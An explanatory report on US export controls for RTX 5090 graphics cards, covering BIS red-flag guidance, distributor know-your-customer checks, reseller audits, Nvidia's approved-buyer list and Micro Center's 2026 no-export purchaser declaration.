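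Under BIS's general "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the regulations, a seller may accept what a customer tells it unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires otherwise. If a red flag comes up, the seller should look into it and hold the sale until it has a satisfactory explanation. BIS also tells companies not to block information that would normally reach them, for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from discussing the destination. A firm can be liable for what its employees know, even if a salesperson hides a worrying remark from the compliance department.

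A distributor that never asks buyers about exports can often truthfully say it knew of none. That claim is much weaker when the buyer is an unknown company placing a large order, because such orders often come with a red flag.

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. In February 2026 it announced a penalty of that size, $252 million, against Applied Materials for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). For 200 RTX 5090s at $7,000 each, the maximum would be $2.8 million. If a distributor earns 5% on the order, or $70,000, the sale makes financial sense only if the chance of that penalty is below 2.5%. Cases over gaming cards are so rare that a distributor might well guess the chance is lower.

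### The May 2025 guidance and boxed gaming cards

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance on the diversion of advanced chips. It lists eleven red flags, seven recommended checks and information to collect from customers. The guidance covers products that meet the total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 4,800, including the RTX 5090. It applies to domestic and foreign customers, so it is relevant to a Texas distributor that sells to a California reseller and exports nothing itself.

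BIS evidently had servers in mind, and some of its red flags are of little use for gaming cards.

| BIS red flag | Use to a distributor of boxed gaming cards |
|---|---|
| A home address, with more chips than one person would use | High |
| Little presence online, or suspicious differences between language versions of a website | High |
| Delivery to a freight forwarder, mail centre or other firm with no need for the chips | High |
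| An end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | High |
| An address shared with, or similar to, that of a company on a US restricted list | High, and the lists are free to search |
| A purchaser in a country that needs a licence | Partial, because the ACA exception covers gaming cards in many of these countries |
| An unknown installation address, or a headquarters or parent company that the buyer won't disclose | Partial, because a shop's stock has no installation address yet |
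| A large increase in purchases after October 2022 | Partial, because the launch of a popular card has the same effect |
| No purchases of controlled chips before October 2022 | None |
| A data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space | None, unless the cards are going to a data centre |
| A cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China | None, unless the buyer rents out computing |

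The flag for customers with no purchases before October 2022 works for data-centre chips, because a company that started buying them after the first controls might be a front. But the RTX 4090 went on sale that month, and the fastest gaming card before it scored just over half the 4,800 threshold, so the flag, taken literally, applies to every shop that has only ever sold gaming cards.

Five of the seven recommended checks work for a distributor. It can find out when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and compare the customer's line of business with the order. It can also warn the customer that exports may need a licence and ask for a signed end-use declaration. The other two checks assume the customer has a data centre. One is a written statement that the site can run the servers, ideally backed by a visit or an independent auditor. The other is extra scrutiny of sites of 10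 megawatts or more. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so it would take about 17,000 of them to reach 10 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of each computer.

BIS also suggests asking whether the customer will use the goods, keep them in stock, rent out their computing power or resell them, and if they will be resold, to whom. A server reseller can often name the buyer because it usually orders for a particular client, but a computer shop that buys 200 cards for its shelves cannot name its future customers. The guidance therefore helps much more with large orders for one project than with stock for retail sale.

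### What binds a distributor

A distributor doesn't break the law by ignoring the May 2025 guidance, but the guidance makes it harder to deny knowledge later. If a distributor sent 200 cards to a flat and they ended up in China, it would struggle to persuade a court that the order hadn't looked suspicious, because BIS had described one almost exactly like it. BIS has long published its general red flags as compliance assistance too, according to the law firm Thompson Hine, and it added eight more in December 2024.

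Binding know-your-customer (KYC) checks mostly apply to firms other than distributors and resellers. A January 2025 rule requires chip factories to run KYC checks and file reports when they export to certain chip designers, as JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists KYC checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions for a licence to send chips such as the H200 to China.

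The November 2026 rule comes closest to a know-your-customer duty for distributors. It requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026), which has little to do with boxed cards. But Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers all of entry 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, so it would include the RTX 5090.

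A distributor that exports RTX 5090s to a foreign data centre therefore probably has a legal duty to investigate the customer. If it sells the same cards to a shop in Ohio, it is not an exporter, and only the general ban on knowingly taking part in a violation applies. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change it.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS imposed this requirement in November 2023. Companies had asked whether it still applied after the agency stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore cannot receive RTX 5090s on the same terms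 as an independent Dubai shop.

The Entity List names foreign companies that exporters cannot supply without a licence. In September 2025, BIS introduced another ownership rule, which extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended it within two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027.

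Congress may add further duties. By May 2026, Gerut had counted eight bills on advanced AI and export controls, including the Safe Chips Act and the Chip Security Act, in addition to 21 bills that a House committee had worked through in one session. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn of a diversion. In November, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a related bill still pending in the Senate.

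### A check on an order for 200 cards

Suppose a four-month-old company in Fremont, California, asks a distributor for 200 RTX 5090s, saying it will build workstations for an animation studio. At October 2026 retail prices, the order is worth about $1.4 million.

The distributor first confirms that the company exists and that the person placing the order works for it. It asks for a business licence, looks up the company in the state register, and calls a phone number it found itself instead of the one on the order form. It also searches the US restricted lists for the company, its directors and its address.

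Ownership is harder to check, because state registers often list a company's managers but not its owners. The distributor can ask the buyer to name its owners and ultimate parent, but may have little to check the answer against. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, found that one of the two companies was among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and that the other had changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. A distributor that searched only for the new name might have found no link to the blacklisted parent.

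If the Fremont company has a Chinese parent, the distributor may still sell to it, because a sale inside California is not an export, but the parent is a reason to ask more about where the cards will go. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had later leased or sold AI chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). In each of those cases, a distributor could have correctly identified the first buyer without knowing who would get the chips next.

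The distributor can then check the premises and the stated use. A workshop that assembles 200 PCs needs benches and storage, which the distributor can see on a video call or a short visit. The buyer also needs enough cases, power supplies and processors for its design, and should be able to say where it is getting them. The distributor can ask for the studio's name and call the studio. If the studio has 30 employees, 200 cards would be nearly seven each, and the buyer would have to explain why.

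If the buyer says it will run all the cards itself, its power supply is worth checking. 200 RTX 5090s can draw 115 kilowatts, more than twice what a large American house's electrical connection can supply. An ordinary office suite would probably need new wiring and cooling, and a buyer with a real plan would know about that work.

A four-month-old company rarely has $1.4 million to spend, so the distributor should also ask how the buyer will pay. The answer may be simple, such as a deposit from the studio. The distributor can insist on payment from the buyer's own bank account, but it will not normally see who put the money there, a difficulty that ALX's and Hao Global's suppliers also had.

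The delivery address should match the workshop's. If the buyer wants the cards sent to an international freight forwarder, the distributor should ask why, since the workshop and its customer are both in California.

If the answers make sense, the distributor asks for a signed end-use declaration and adds terms to the sales contract. BIS recommends that customers promise to follow the export rules and to pass the same requirements on to their own customers, through what lawyers call a flow-down clause. Here the Fremont company would have to put the requirements into its contract with the studio. If the studio still exported the cards, the distributor could take action against the Fremont company if it had left out the clause, but the distributor would have no contract with the studio.

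The distributor then records the serial numbers and keeps them with the declaration, the invoice, the delivery receipt and a note of who approved the sale and why. The regulations require exporters to keep records for five years, which is a sensible minimum for domestic orders too. If the distributor still has small doubts, it can deliver 50 cards first and ask to see them installed in finished computers before it sends more.

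If a red flag remains unexplained, the distributor should refuse the order. It generally has no duty to report a suspicious domestic buyer, but it can send BIS a tip. A tip may do more good than the refusal, because the buyer can try another distributor that will not know about the first enquiry. If both distributors reported the buyer, BIS could connect the two enquiries.

The documents matter less than the distributor's attempts to confirm them. Gerut reports prosecutors' unproven allegations about the 750 servers supposedly bound for Thailand. Prosecutors say the defendants used a group chat to work out how to convince compliance staff that the end users were Thai, and that one of them wrote that he had already faked the kind of material they needed. After that order fell through, the group allegedly tried to buy 500 more servers and failed again.

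Full checks on a 200-card order might take an employee two days and cost $1,000, or $5 a card. That is a small share of the $70,000 the distributor would earn at a 5% margin. On an order for two cards, the same work would cost more than the $700 profit. Distributors therefore have to set a threshold for full checks, and buyers can respond by splitting their orders. Twenty orders for ten cards each may go unnoticed unless the distributor adds up orders that share an owner, an address or a bank account.

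### Reseller audits

A KYC check relies on what a buyer says it will do, while a reseller audit checks afterwards whether the buyer did it. The right to audit normally comes from a contract, so a firm can usually audit only its direct customers. A board partner can audit a distributor, and a distributor can audit a reseller, if their sales agreement allows it. BIS has separate legal powers to inspect exporters' records, and it can check on goods abroad if the host government cooperates.

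Most of the audit is ordinary stock accounting. Suppose a reseller started the quarter with 40 RTX 5090s, bought 500 and has 90 left. It should have sales invoices for 450. The auditor compares the serial numbers of the remaining cards with the distributor's shipping records, because a reseller could replace missing cards with cards from elsewhere. The auditor then picks out the large sales, asks for proof of delivery and calls the customers.

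Suppose a reseller sold 150 cards to individual shoppers and 300 to a single company. The reseller's books are in order, and the company confirms that it received the cards but says it has since sold them. The audit ends there because the company never agreed to show its own books to anyone. An audit of MSI's distributors might have stopped at the same point for the five pallets. A flow-down clause can extend audit rights to the next buyer, but only if every seller in the chain includes it and somebody is willing to enforce it. The 150 cards sold to shoppers are even harder to trace, since some receipts may have no names.

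Audits paid for by board partners also involve a conflict of interest. A board partner earns money on every card its distributors sell, so it could lose sales if the auditor finds that a large customer has been supplying smugglers. Government inspectors do not have this conflict, but there are far fewer of them. Resellers may still be more careful if they expect an audit, even one that would miss a determined smuggler. No public figures show how often board partners audit the distributors of their gaming cards, or what they have found.

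### Nvidia's approved-buyer list

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had removed more than half of the Asian customers it previously allowed to buy its AI chips. The newspaper's three sources said Nvidia had drawn up a new internal list of approved buyers (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half*). Nvidia concentrated on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and it allowed rejected companies to reapply if they made changes (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*).

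Under pressure from Washington, Nvidia had sent inspectors and phoned customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). Its decision to cut more than half of the customers from the list suggests that it had been selling to many firms that could not pass a closer check. Those firms were not necessarily all smugglers, since some may have been too small to justify the work or unable to document their own customers.

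Some people in Washington were dissatisfied with the new list. On 2 October, the day after the EarthMade arrest, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

Nvidia tightened its controls several more times that autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that cloud companies in the region that want to become official partners must now reportedly join Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps Nvidia track where its AI chips are. A week after the November rule took effect, The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that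 Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. On 1 December, Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, described three new senior posts for compliance, security and intelligence, all answering to the chief executive.

All these measures concern AI chips and the servers that contain them. Nvidia has not publicly announced an approved-buyer list, inspections or tracking for GeForce cards, and there is no good evidence that it applies the July list to them. A distributor in Singapore that lost its approval for AI servers may still be able to buy RTX 5090s in bulk from a board partner.

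Since late 2017, Nvidia's licence for the GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use a GeForce card, has barred most use in data centres. But anyone can download the driver and accept the licence without an identity check.

The company could probably do more through its board partners, because they all depend on it for chips. It could require them to fill large orders only for distributors that run KYC checks, or to report any customer that buys more than 100 cards. It would first have to overcome the reluctance of board partners and distributors to share their customer lists. A list of approved distributors would be easier to manage than a list of end users, but it would not help once a distributor had resold the cards.

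### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's AI chips, was a far more visible customer than any buyer of gaming cards. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. A know-your-customer check could therefore have found its origins. By late 2025, U.S. and Singaporean officials were examining its purchases.

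American officials became suspicious partly because Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. A data centre with 20 megawatts, for example, can run about 1,500 servers if each needs 13 kilowatts, including cooling. If its owner has imported 3,000, about half of them must be somewhere else or switched off. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove diversion, since there may be an innocent explanation, such as a building that is behind schedule.

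Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. An inspection could support that statement for the servers the inspector saw that day, but it would not account for the others or show where any of them went later. Inspections can also give false reassurance, and Tom's Hardware mentions accusations that smugglers deceived inspectors in other cases.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, citing concerns that AI chips were reaching China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026). A listing is an administrative decision that doesn't require a conviction. A supplier that searched the list for Megaspeed in October would not have found it, even though the investigations had been public for almost a year. Because the rule on affiliates is still suspended, any affiliate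 the government missed would not automatically face the same restrictions.

Officials could compare large purchases, import records and declared data-centre capacity, and they still took a long time to act. A distributor of gaming cards has much less information, because 200 cards fit in a spare room and there is no declared figure for how many RTX 5090s a computer shop should be able to sell.

### Who should do the checking, and who should pay

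Nvidia puts much of the responsibility on the companies that sell and use its products. A spokesperson told Gerut that Nvidia's partners must commit to strict compliance and that the company's own checks had led to prosecutions. Morales reported that Nvidia warned customers in November that they could face lawsuits under the new rule if they served Chinese clients.

The company also argues that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. That is plausible for a large server cluster, which needs regular maintenance. But an RTX 5090 runs on a free driver and a repair shop in Shenzhen can fix it, so the lack of support is a weak deterrent.

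Some American politicians want Nvidia and other chip makers to be responsible for checking customers. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a House member had called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule so that chip makers check their customers adequately. In the November rule, BIS divided the work among exporters, foreign factories and data centres.

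Distributors of gaming cards have said little in public. The closest comparison is a Texas lawsuit in which Ukrainian citizens are trying to hold Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics liable for chips found in Russian weapons. Gerut reports that the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they had not made the sales themselves. Mouser denies the allegations and says it is committed to following the export rules. A card distributor could also argue that it had not made the sale to a reseller's customer, and under current US law that argument would often hold unless the distributor had ignored a red flag.

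A $5 check adds little to the price of a $7,000 card, so cost is a poor reason not to check bulk orders. Distributors have more reason to worry about losing orders to less careful competitors. A binding rule for all orders above, say, 50 cards would remove the disadvantage of being careful within the United States. It would be harder to enforce against distributors in Dubai or Singapore, even though US re-export rules still apply to the cards there.

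The government would also need staff to follow up on the reports. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Gerut says would double the export-control workforce. Those employees would cover every kind of controlled product, so they would probably notice an order for 200 gaming cards only if a seller reported it.

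## 2025–2026: shops ask buyers where the card will go

Micro Center dropped its raffle in March 2022 and its 30-day limit a month later. An employee, JS_MC (2022), announced both changes in a forum thread since retitled *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs*. The chain brought rationing back for the RTX 5090 in January 2025.

For the launch, JS_MC (2025) announced a limit of one card per customer and ruled out online orders and reservations. Shortly before opening, staff would hand out vouchers in line, first come, first served. A voucher guaranteed a card but not a particular model. Notebookcheck reported that people were camping outside the store in Tustin, California, before launch day. Some stores had only four RTX 5090s, according to Tech4Gamers' *Many Micro Center Stores Got Less Than 5 RTX 5090 Units*. Best Buy and Newegg sold out too, and TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 was pretty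 much a paper launch* suggested prebuilt PCs as a more expensive way to get a card.

Selling in person kept bots out of the line, but the same people could still be at the front every time. In *I Need To Vent...Please MC Help Us*, a post on Micro Center's forum, a customer complained of missing out three times behind the same four people. The customer said that on the last occasion, the man just ahead photographed his voucher and listed it on OfferUp, a second-hand marketplace, before entering the store, and that this was the man's fifth RTX 5090 since the launch.

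That is one angry customer's account, and the man may not have broken any rule. JS_MC had described the limit as applying on launch day, so someone who bought one card on each of five mornings would have kept to it. The raffle and the 30-day limit of 2021 would have made such repeat purchases much harder.

The announcement also did not define "customer", so it was unclear who counted as one. In *What is a 'customer' according to Micro Center?*, a married buyer asked whether a couple at the same address could each buy an RTX 5080. Someone replied that they believed the limit was per household, because two cards at one address would look like scalping.

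### A domestic-use rule in Japan

A shop in Japan went further than a purchase limit and sold the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 only for use inside the country, according to PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is only selling RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 GPUs*. The shop did not say how it would enforce this. PC Gamer presumed that tourists had been buying cards to take home or resell, and doubted that staff would ask for proof of residence. Even if they did, a resident could buy a card and give it to a tourist.

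The choice of cards suggests that the shop was mainly protecting its stock. The RTX 5080 is slow enough to export to China without a licence, so a shop worried about American law would have had no reason to include it.

Shops that deliver can enforce a rule like this more easily because they know where the parcel is going. PC Gamer recalled that Overclockers UK, a British seller, had stopped selling to customers in the United States around the launch of the RTX 30 series because of high demand. Staff at a shop counter would need to see proof of residence. Micro Center came close to such a rule in 2021 by requiring a state-issued ID. That year, its Brooklyn store turned away a student who offered a passport and then a foreign driver's licence. JS_MC said the store had been right to refuse the passport.

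The Japanese shop apparently did not make buyers sign anything, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a shop elsewhere in Asia asking for a written promise not to export.

### Micro Center's purchaser declaration

Around 1 October 2026, a Reddit user named Krothic bought a PowerSpec AI90, a Micro Center own-brand PC with an RTX 5090, from the Tustin store. The manager would not complete the sale until Krothic had filled in a form and let the store scan a driver's licence. Krothic posted a photo of the form and wrote that this was "a new thing starting just about two days ago", as quoted in *RTX 5090 Buyer Asked To Sign A Resale Loyalty Pledge* (Kotzer, 2026).

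The form is a single page titled "advanced computing product purchaser declaration", according to TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form*. The buyer provides a full legal name, address, phone number, email address and government-issued photo ID. If someone else will use the product, the buyer must also name that person or company and state where the product will be installed and what it is for, according to *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) also lists the installation site as a required disclosure.

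The buyer then promises that the product is for their own personal or business use in the United States, or that they have "accurately identified the actual end user above", as TechSpot quotes the form. The buyer also promises that the product will stay in the United States, and may not export, transfer, resell or supply it in a way that causes it to leave the country, whatever the destination or reason.

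The form also states, under the words "no export, no exceptions", that Micro Center will not sell to anyone who intends to send the product out of the United States.

This is an end-use declaration much like the ones server makers use, but shorter. The space for a place of installation makes sense for a rack of servers, which stays where technicians put it, but less sense for a gaming card, whose owner may move flats while still using it.

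### How widely Micro Center used the form

Krothic photographed the form, so the evidence for it is good, but most of that evidence comes from one purchase in one store. The manager presented the form as a new policy, and news sites soon described it as a chain-wide rule. Niederste-Berg wrote in *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* that it covered complete PCs as well as single cards, which would close the gap left by a rule that covered only boxed cards.

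Other customers described similar experiences in the comments under Krothic's post. Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo* (2026) reports that some of these involved other places and GPU models, and went back to the previous year. 凤凰网 mentioned a commenter who had filled in a similar but longer form when buying a GPU from a different retailer in summer 2025. If that is right, Micro Center was not the first American shop to use such a form. None of these commenters seems to have posted a form to compare with Krothic's.

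Micro Center did not respond when Tom's Hardware asked about the form, and neither Nvidia nor the US government appears to have said publicly that it requested one. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) noted that the paperwork follows federal guidance against diversion but does not seem to be a federal requirement. BIS published that guidance in May 2025, so it doesn't explain why the chain would start using the form at the end of September 2026.

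A general increase in smuggling prosecutions is a more plausible reason for Micro Center's form than the EarthMade case. The grand jury indicted EarthMade's owner at about the time the form came into use in Tustin, and Jornal 24 Horas mentioned his arrest in its report on the form. But nobody has named Micro Center as a supplier in that case, and a chain would probably need more than a day or two to draft a declaration and send it to its stores. Micro Center may also have acted because a supplier asked it to, or because managers had noticed suspicious buyers.

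The form may have applied to few boxed cards in the following weeks. On 16 October, Schroth (2026) reported in *The RTX 5090 Has Vanished from NVIDIA's Marketplace* that the card was gone from the GPU selector on Nvidia's site and that Micro Center now listed it as "Not Carried". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center* linked this to rumours of a production halt. The card disappeared from both places within about a day, so a supply problem is a better explanation than the form.

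### Exports and resales the form rules out

The promise Micro Center requires from customers rules out many exports that US law allows. A buyer who moves to Japan for work can legally take an RTX 5090 along without a licence, but doing so would break the promise. The same is true of someone who mails the card to a sister in Canada.

A total ban does have practical advantages for a shop. A clerk doesn't need to know which countries require a licence, and a smuggler can't get past the question by naming a harmless country. In several of the server cases, the buyers gave Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand as the destination. A shop that accepted "Japan" couldn't find out whether the card stayed there. Micro Center is also free to refuse a lawful export, just as it can limit customers to one card.

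Reports differ on whether a buyer may later resell the card to another American. Kotzer understood the form to mean that the buyer could not resell the card or even give it away, and the headline in 凤凰网 also mentioned a ban on resale. TechSpot reported that the ban covers only resales and transfers that cause the product to leave the United States. TechSpot's reading fits the policy statement better. As Jornal 24 Horas translated it, the statement lists exporting, reselling and transferring and then adds "or in any other way" making the product leave the country, so resale is one of several ways a card could go abroad. A total ban would also be hard to reconcile with Micro Center's trade-in programme, which gives customers store credit for used cards.

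The promise about the end user probably restricts quick resales. A scalper who plans to sell the card online that evening is not buying it for personal or business use in any ordinary sense, and cannot name an end user who hasn't yet bought it. A gamer who sells the card after using it for two years was telling the truth when they bought it.

| What the buyer does | Under the declaration | Under US export law |
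|---|---|---|
| Sells the card to a neighbour after two years | Probably allowed, though Kotzer's reading would forbid it | Not an export |
| Sells it the same evening to an American whom the form doesn't name | Probably breaks the promise | Not an export |
| Takes it along on a move to Japan | Breaks the promise | Lawful without a licence |
| Sells it to a stranger who later ships it to China | Unclear | The buyer is not liable without knowledge of the plan |
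| Mails it to Shenzhen | Breaks the promise | Illegal without a licence or a licence exception |

The form is most awkward when a buyer later sells the system to a stranger. TechSpot asked what would happen if a buyer sold the system second-hand years later and the new owner sold it overseas, or if a thief took it abroad. Read literally, the form commits the first buyer to a promise that the product will remain in the United States, which nobody can guarantee once they no longer own it. Only the first buyer signs the form, so the second owner has made no such promise.

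### The consequences of a false signature

According to the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026), the store manager said that the buyer takes on criminal liability. Kotzer found the penalties unclear.

Signing a shop's declaration does not change which exports are crimes. Under US export law, someone who mails an RTX 5090 to Shenzhen, knowing that this is illegal, faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, whether or not they signed one. A buyer who signs and then takes the card to Japan has committed no export offence. Micro Center could in theory sue that buyer for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show that it lost money as a result. It could more easily refuse to sell to them again.

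It's harder to say whether the lie itself is a crime when a buyer signs the form already intending to smuggle the card. The export regulations forbid false statements that reach the government through another person, but a shop normally keeps this form in its own files. Prosecutors could try a fraud charge instead, as prosecutors in Singapore did over the Dell and Super Micro servers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that lying to get someone into a deal can be federal fraud even if the victim loses no money. An American prosecutor probably wouldn't bring such a charge over one gaming card. Congress has made the lie itself a crime when a buyer misstates who a gun is for on the federal purchase form, but it has passed no similar law for graphics cards.

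The signed form is most useful as evidence. To convict a smuggler, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the export was illegal, and someone who bought a card in a shop can plausibly say that nobody mentioned any rules. That excuse is much weaker if the buyer signed a page headed "no export, no exceptions". But the form is good evidence of a lie only if the buyer already planned to export the card when signing. Someone who bought the card to play games and accepted an offer from abroad six months later broke the promise but didn't lie when signing it.

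The form could also deter people whom brokers pay to buy cards for them. A student willing to stand in line for $100 may reconsider if the job involves handing over a driver's licence and signing a false statement about a $7,000 card. Any recruit could later give investigators the broker's name. Deterring these buyers is probably the form's most useful effect, but it depends on whether they believe somebody might check.

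### The shop's own liability

Micro Center is liable only if it knowingly takes part in an export violation, and it may generally rely on what a customer says unless there is a red flag. The form puts the customer's statement in writing, so if a card later turns up in Shenzhen, Micro Center can show that the buyer promised to keep it in the United States.

For an ordinary sale, the form gives the shop little protection. A shop that didn't ask wouldn't know where the card was going, and shops rarely face penalties for selling one gaming PC. The form is more useful when a clerk has doubts. If a customer pays cash for a PC and can't say what it is for, the manager might ask for an explanation, and a written answer would help show that the shop had not avoided finding out.

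Yet the form also gives the shop information that it could later regret ignoring. Suppose three people come in on the same Saturday, and each names the same trading company as the end user. The manager would otherwise have seen three unrelated sales, but together the forms amount to a red flag, and investigators could ask why nobody had compared them. A customer who gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the place of installation presents the same problem. Nobody outside the chain seems to know whether Micro Center compares the forms across its stores or only files them.

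Keeping scans of driver's licences also creates a risk, because a thief who stole them would have the names and home addresses of people who own a $7,000 card. California restricts why a business may scan a licence, but it allows scans to prevent fraud or material misrepresentation, and Micro Center could argue that checking end-use declarations qualifies.

### The missing serial number

HardverFokusz.hu reported that the manager also said the hardware could be traced by serial number. Niederste-Berg gave tracing as one of the aims, so that someone could follow an illegally exported card back. But the form has no space for a serial number, according to 凤凰网 and Jornal 24 Horas. (The second of these drew on Tom's Hardware, and the first may have done so too, so they may not be independent.)

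Both the manager and the reports could be right if the till records the number separately, but no published account settles this. One indirect clue is that JS_MC's launch announcement limits the trade-in programme to cards the customer originally bought from Micro Center, so staff need some way to match a used card to an old sale. A serial number in the sales record would be the most reliable, though a receipt might be enough.

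Krothic bought a PC, so the till might have recorded the PC's serial number but not the graphics card's. Micro Center is better able than most shops to link the two, because PowerSpec is its own brand. If it records which card goes into which computer, it can trace a card removed from its PC to a buyer. Otherwise, the form identifies only the owner of the PC, and the card may be in another country.

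Board partners' records could help trace the earlier part of the route. After the photograph of five pallets of RTX 5090s appeared, MSI said it tracks serial numbers globally and that the cards came from "overseas retail markets", according to TweakTown's *MSI denies involvement after a shipment of its GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs*. If MSI meant that someone had collected the cards from shops, checks at the counter matter more than the court cases suggest. But the phrase could also mean countries where MSI officially sells the card, and a distributor there might have sold all five pallets in one transaction. MSI did not publish the serial numbers or name a shop.

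### Buyers' reactions

Krothic "had no problem" with the form and found it interesting. TechRadar reported that others approved of it as a measure against scalpers, while critics found it annoying or pointless. TechSpot doubted that the form could be enforced or would stop people who were selling the chips to China, and saw it as another reason not to buy an RTX 5090.

The supporters have a point that the ID scan lets a shop recognise a repeat buyer. The promise is less effective against scalpers, because most of them sell to other Americans and risk very little by falsely claiming to buy for personal use. A strict purchase limit with an ID check would deter them just as well without asking honest customers where they plan to install the card.

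Some managers reportedly asked for more than a signature. According to Kotzer, the most popular comment under Krothic's post came from someone who was questioned by a manager at another store and had to show photos to prove they were a gamer. Unlike a signature, a photo is some evidence of use, but a smuggler can borrow one. The test also works against people with legal reasons to buy the card, such as film editors or students who train small AI models, because they may have no gaming set-up to show.

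Two commenters claimed that Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. TechSpot reported these claims without confirming them, and the published accounts of the form do not mention a lifetime limit. The refusals could have been one manager's decision or a misunderstanding.

If Micro Center has such a rule, it is far stricter than the 2021 limit, which allowed each customer about 12 cards a year. A broker who wanted 120 cards in a year would have needed ten helpers under the old limit and would need 120 under the new one. The rule would work even if all the helpers lied on the form, because it relies on the shop's own sales records. It would also stop a gamer whose first card was stolen from buying another, and a parent from buying one for each of two children.

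## How far sales records can follow a card

Sales records can deter bulk purchases, help sellers or investigators detect bulk buyers, and let investigators trace a card in China back to the shop that sold it. Each of these uses requires different information, so a shop can have a good system for one and nothing useful for the others.

### Deterring, detecting and tracing

Sales records deter buyers only if the shop confirms a name and the buyer thinks somebody may follow it up. The records don't need serial numbers to have this effect, and they could even go unread as long as buyers don't find out. ID checks put less pressure on a broker than on the helpers who buy the cards, since a broker who makes $700 on each of 500 cards earns $350,000 and never shows a licence.

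Detecting a bulk buyer requires comparing sales for details they might share, such as a name, address, phone number or payment card. Serial numbers don't help, because every GPU has a different one. A GPU bought in Los Angeles on Saturday can be in Hong Kong by Monday, so a shop that compares its records once a month will mostly find buyers whose GPUs are already gone, though it could still refuse their next order.

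To trace a card, an investigator starts with the card itself, or a photograph of its box, and works back through the board partner and the distributor to a shop and a buyer's name. This requires a record linking the serial number to the buyer, which may have to be kept for years. A card sold on its own is as easy to trace as one from a pallet. Tracing comes too late to stop the export, but it may show the investigator which seller to watch. Micro Center's form apparently has no space for a serial number, so it is more useful for deterrence than for tracing.

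*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar gap in export controls generally. The controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after the sale, notice diversion through third countries and stop buyers from combining many slower chips, but they provide no way to do any of these things.

### The share of cards that investigators could trace

A card can be traced only if every step succeeds. The shares below are invented for illustration, and each is a share of the cards still traceable after the steps above it.

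| Link | Illustrative share | Cards traceable if this link alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| The shop records the serial number with the buyer's name | 60% | 4.0% |
| The shop keeps the record, and investigators can search it | 80% | 3.0% |
| The serial number is still readable when someone finds the card | 50% | 4.8% |
| Records cover every resale before the export | 10% | 24% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.024, so investigators could trace 2.4% of the cards to the person who exported them. If every shop scanned every serial number, this would rise only to 4%, so money spent on better scanners would be mostly wasted while so few resales were recorded. Even if the first three shares were all 100%, investigators could trace only 10% of the cards, because nine in ten would still have passed through an unrecorded resale.

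The first three links alone lead to the original buyer in 24% of cases. This helps because the original buyer may remember who bought the card from them or still have the messages. But a gamer who sold a card for cash two years ago may have no idea who bought it.

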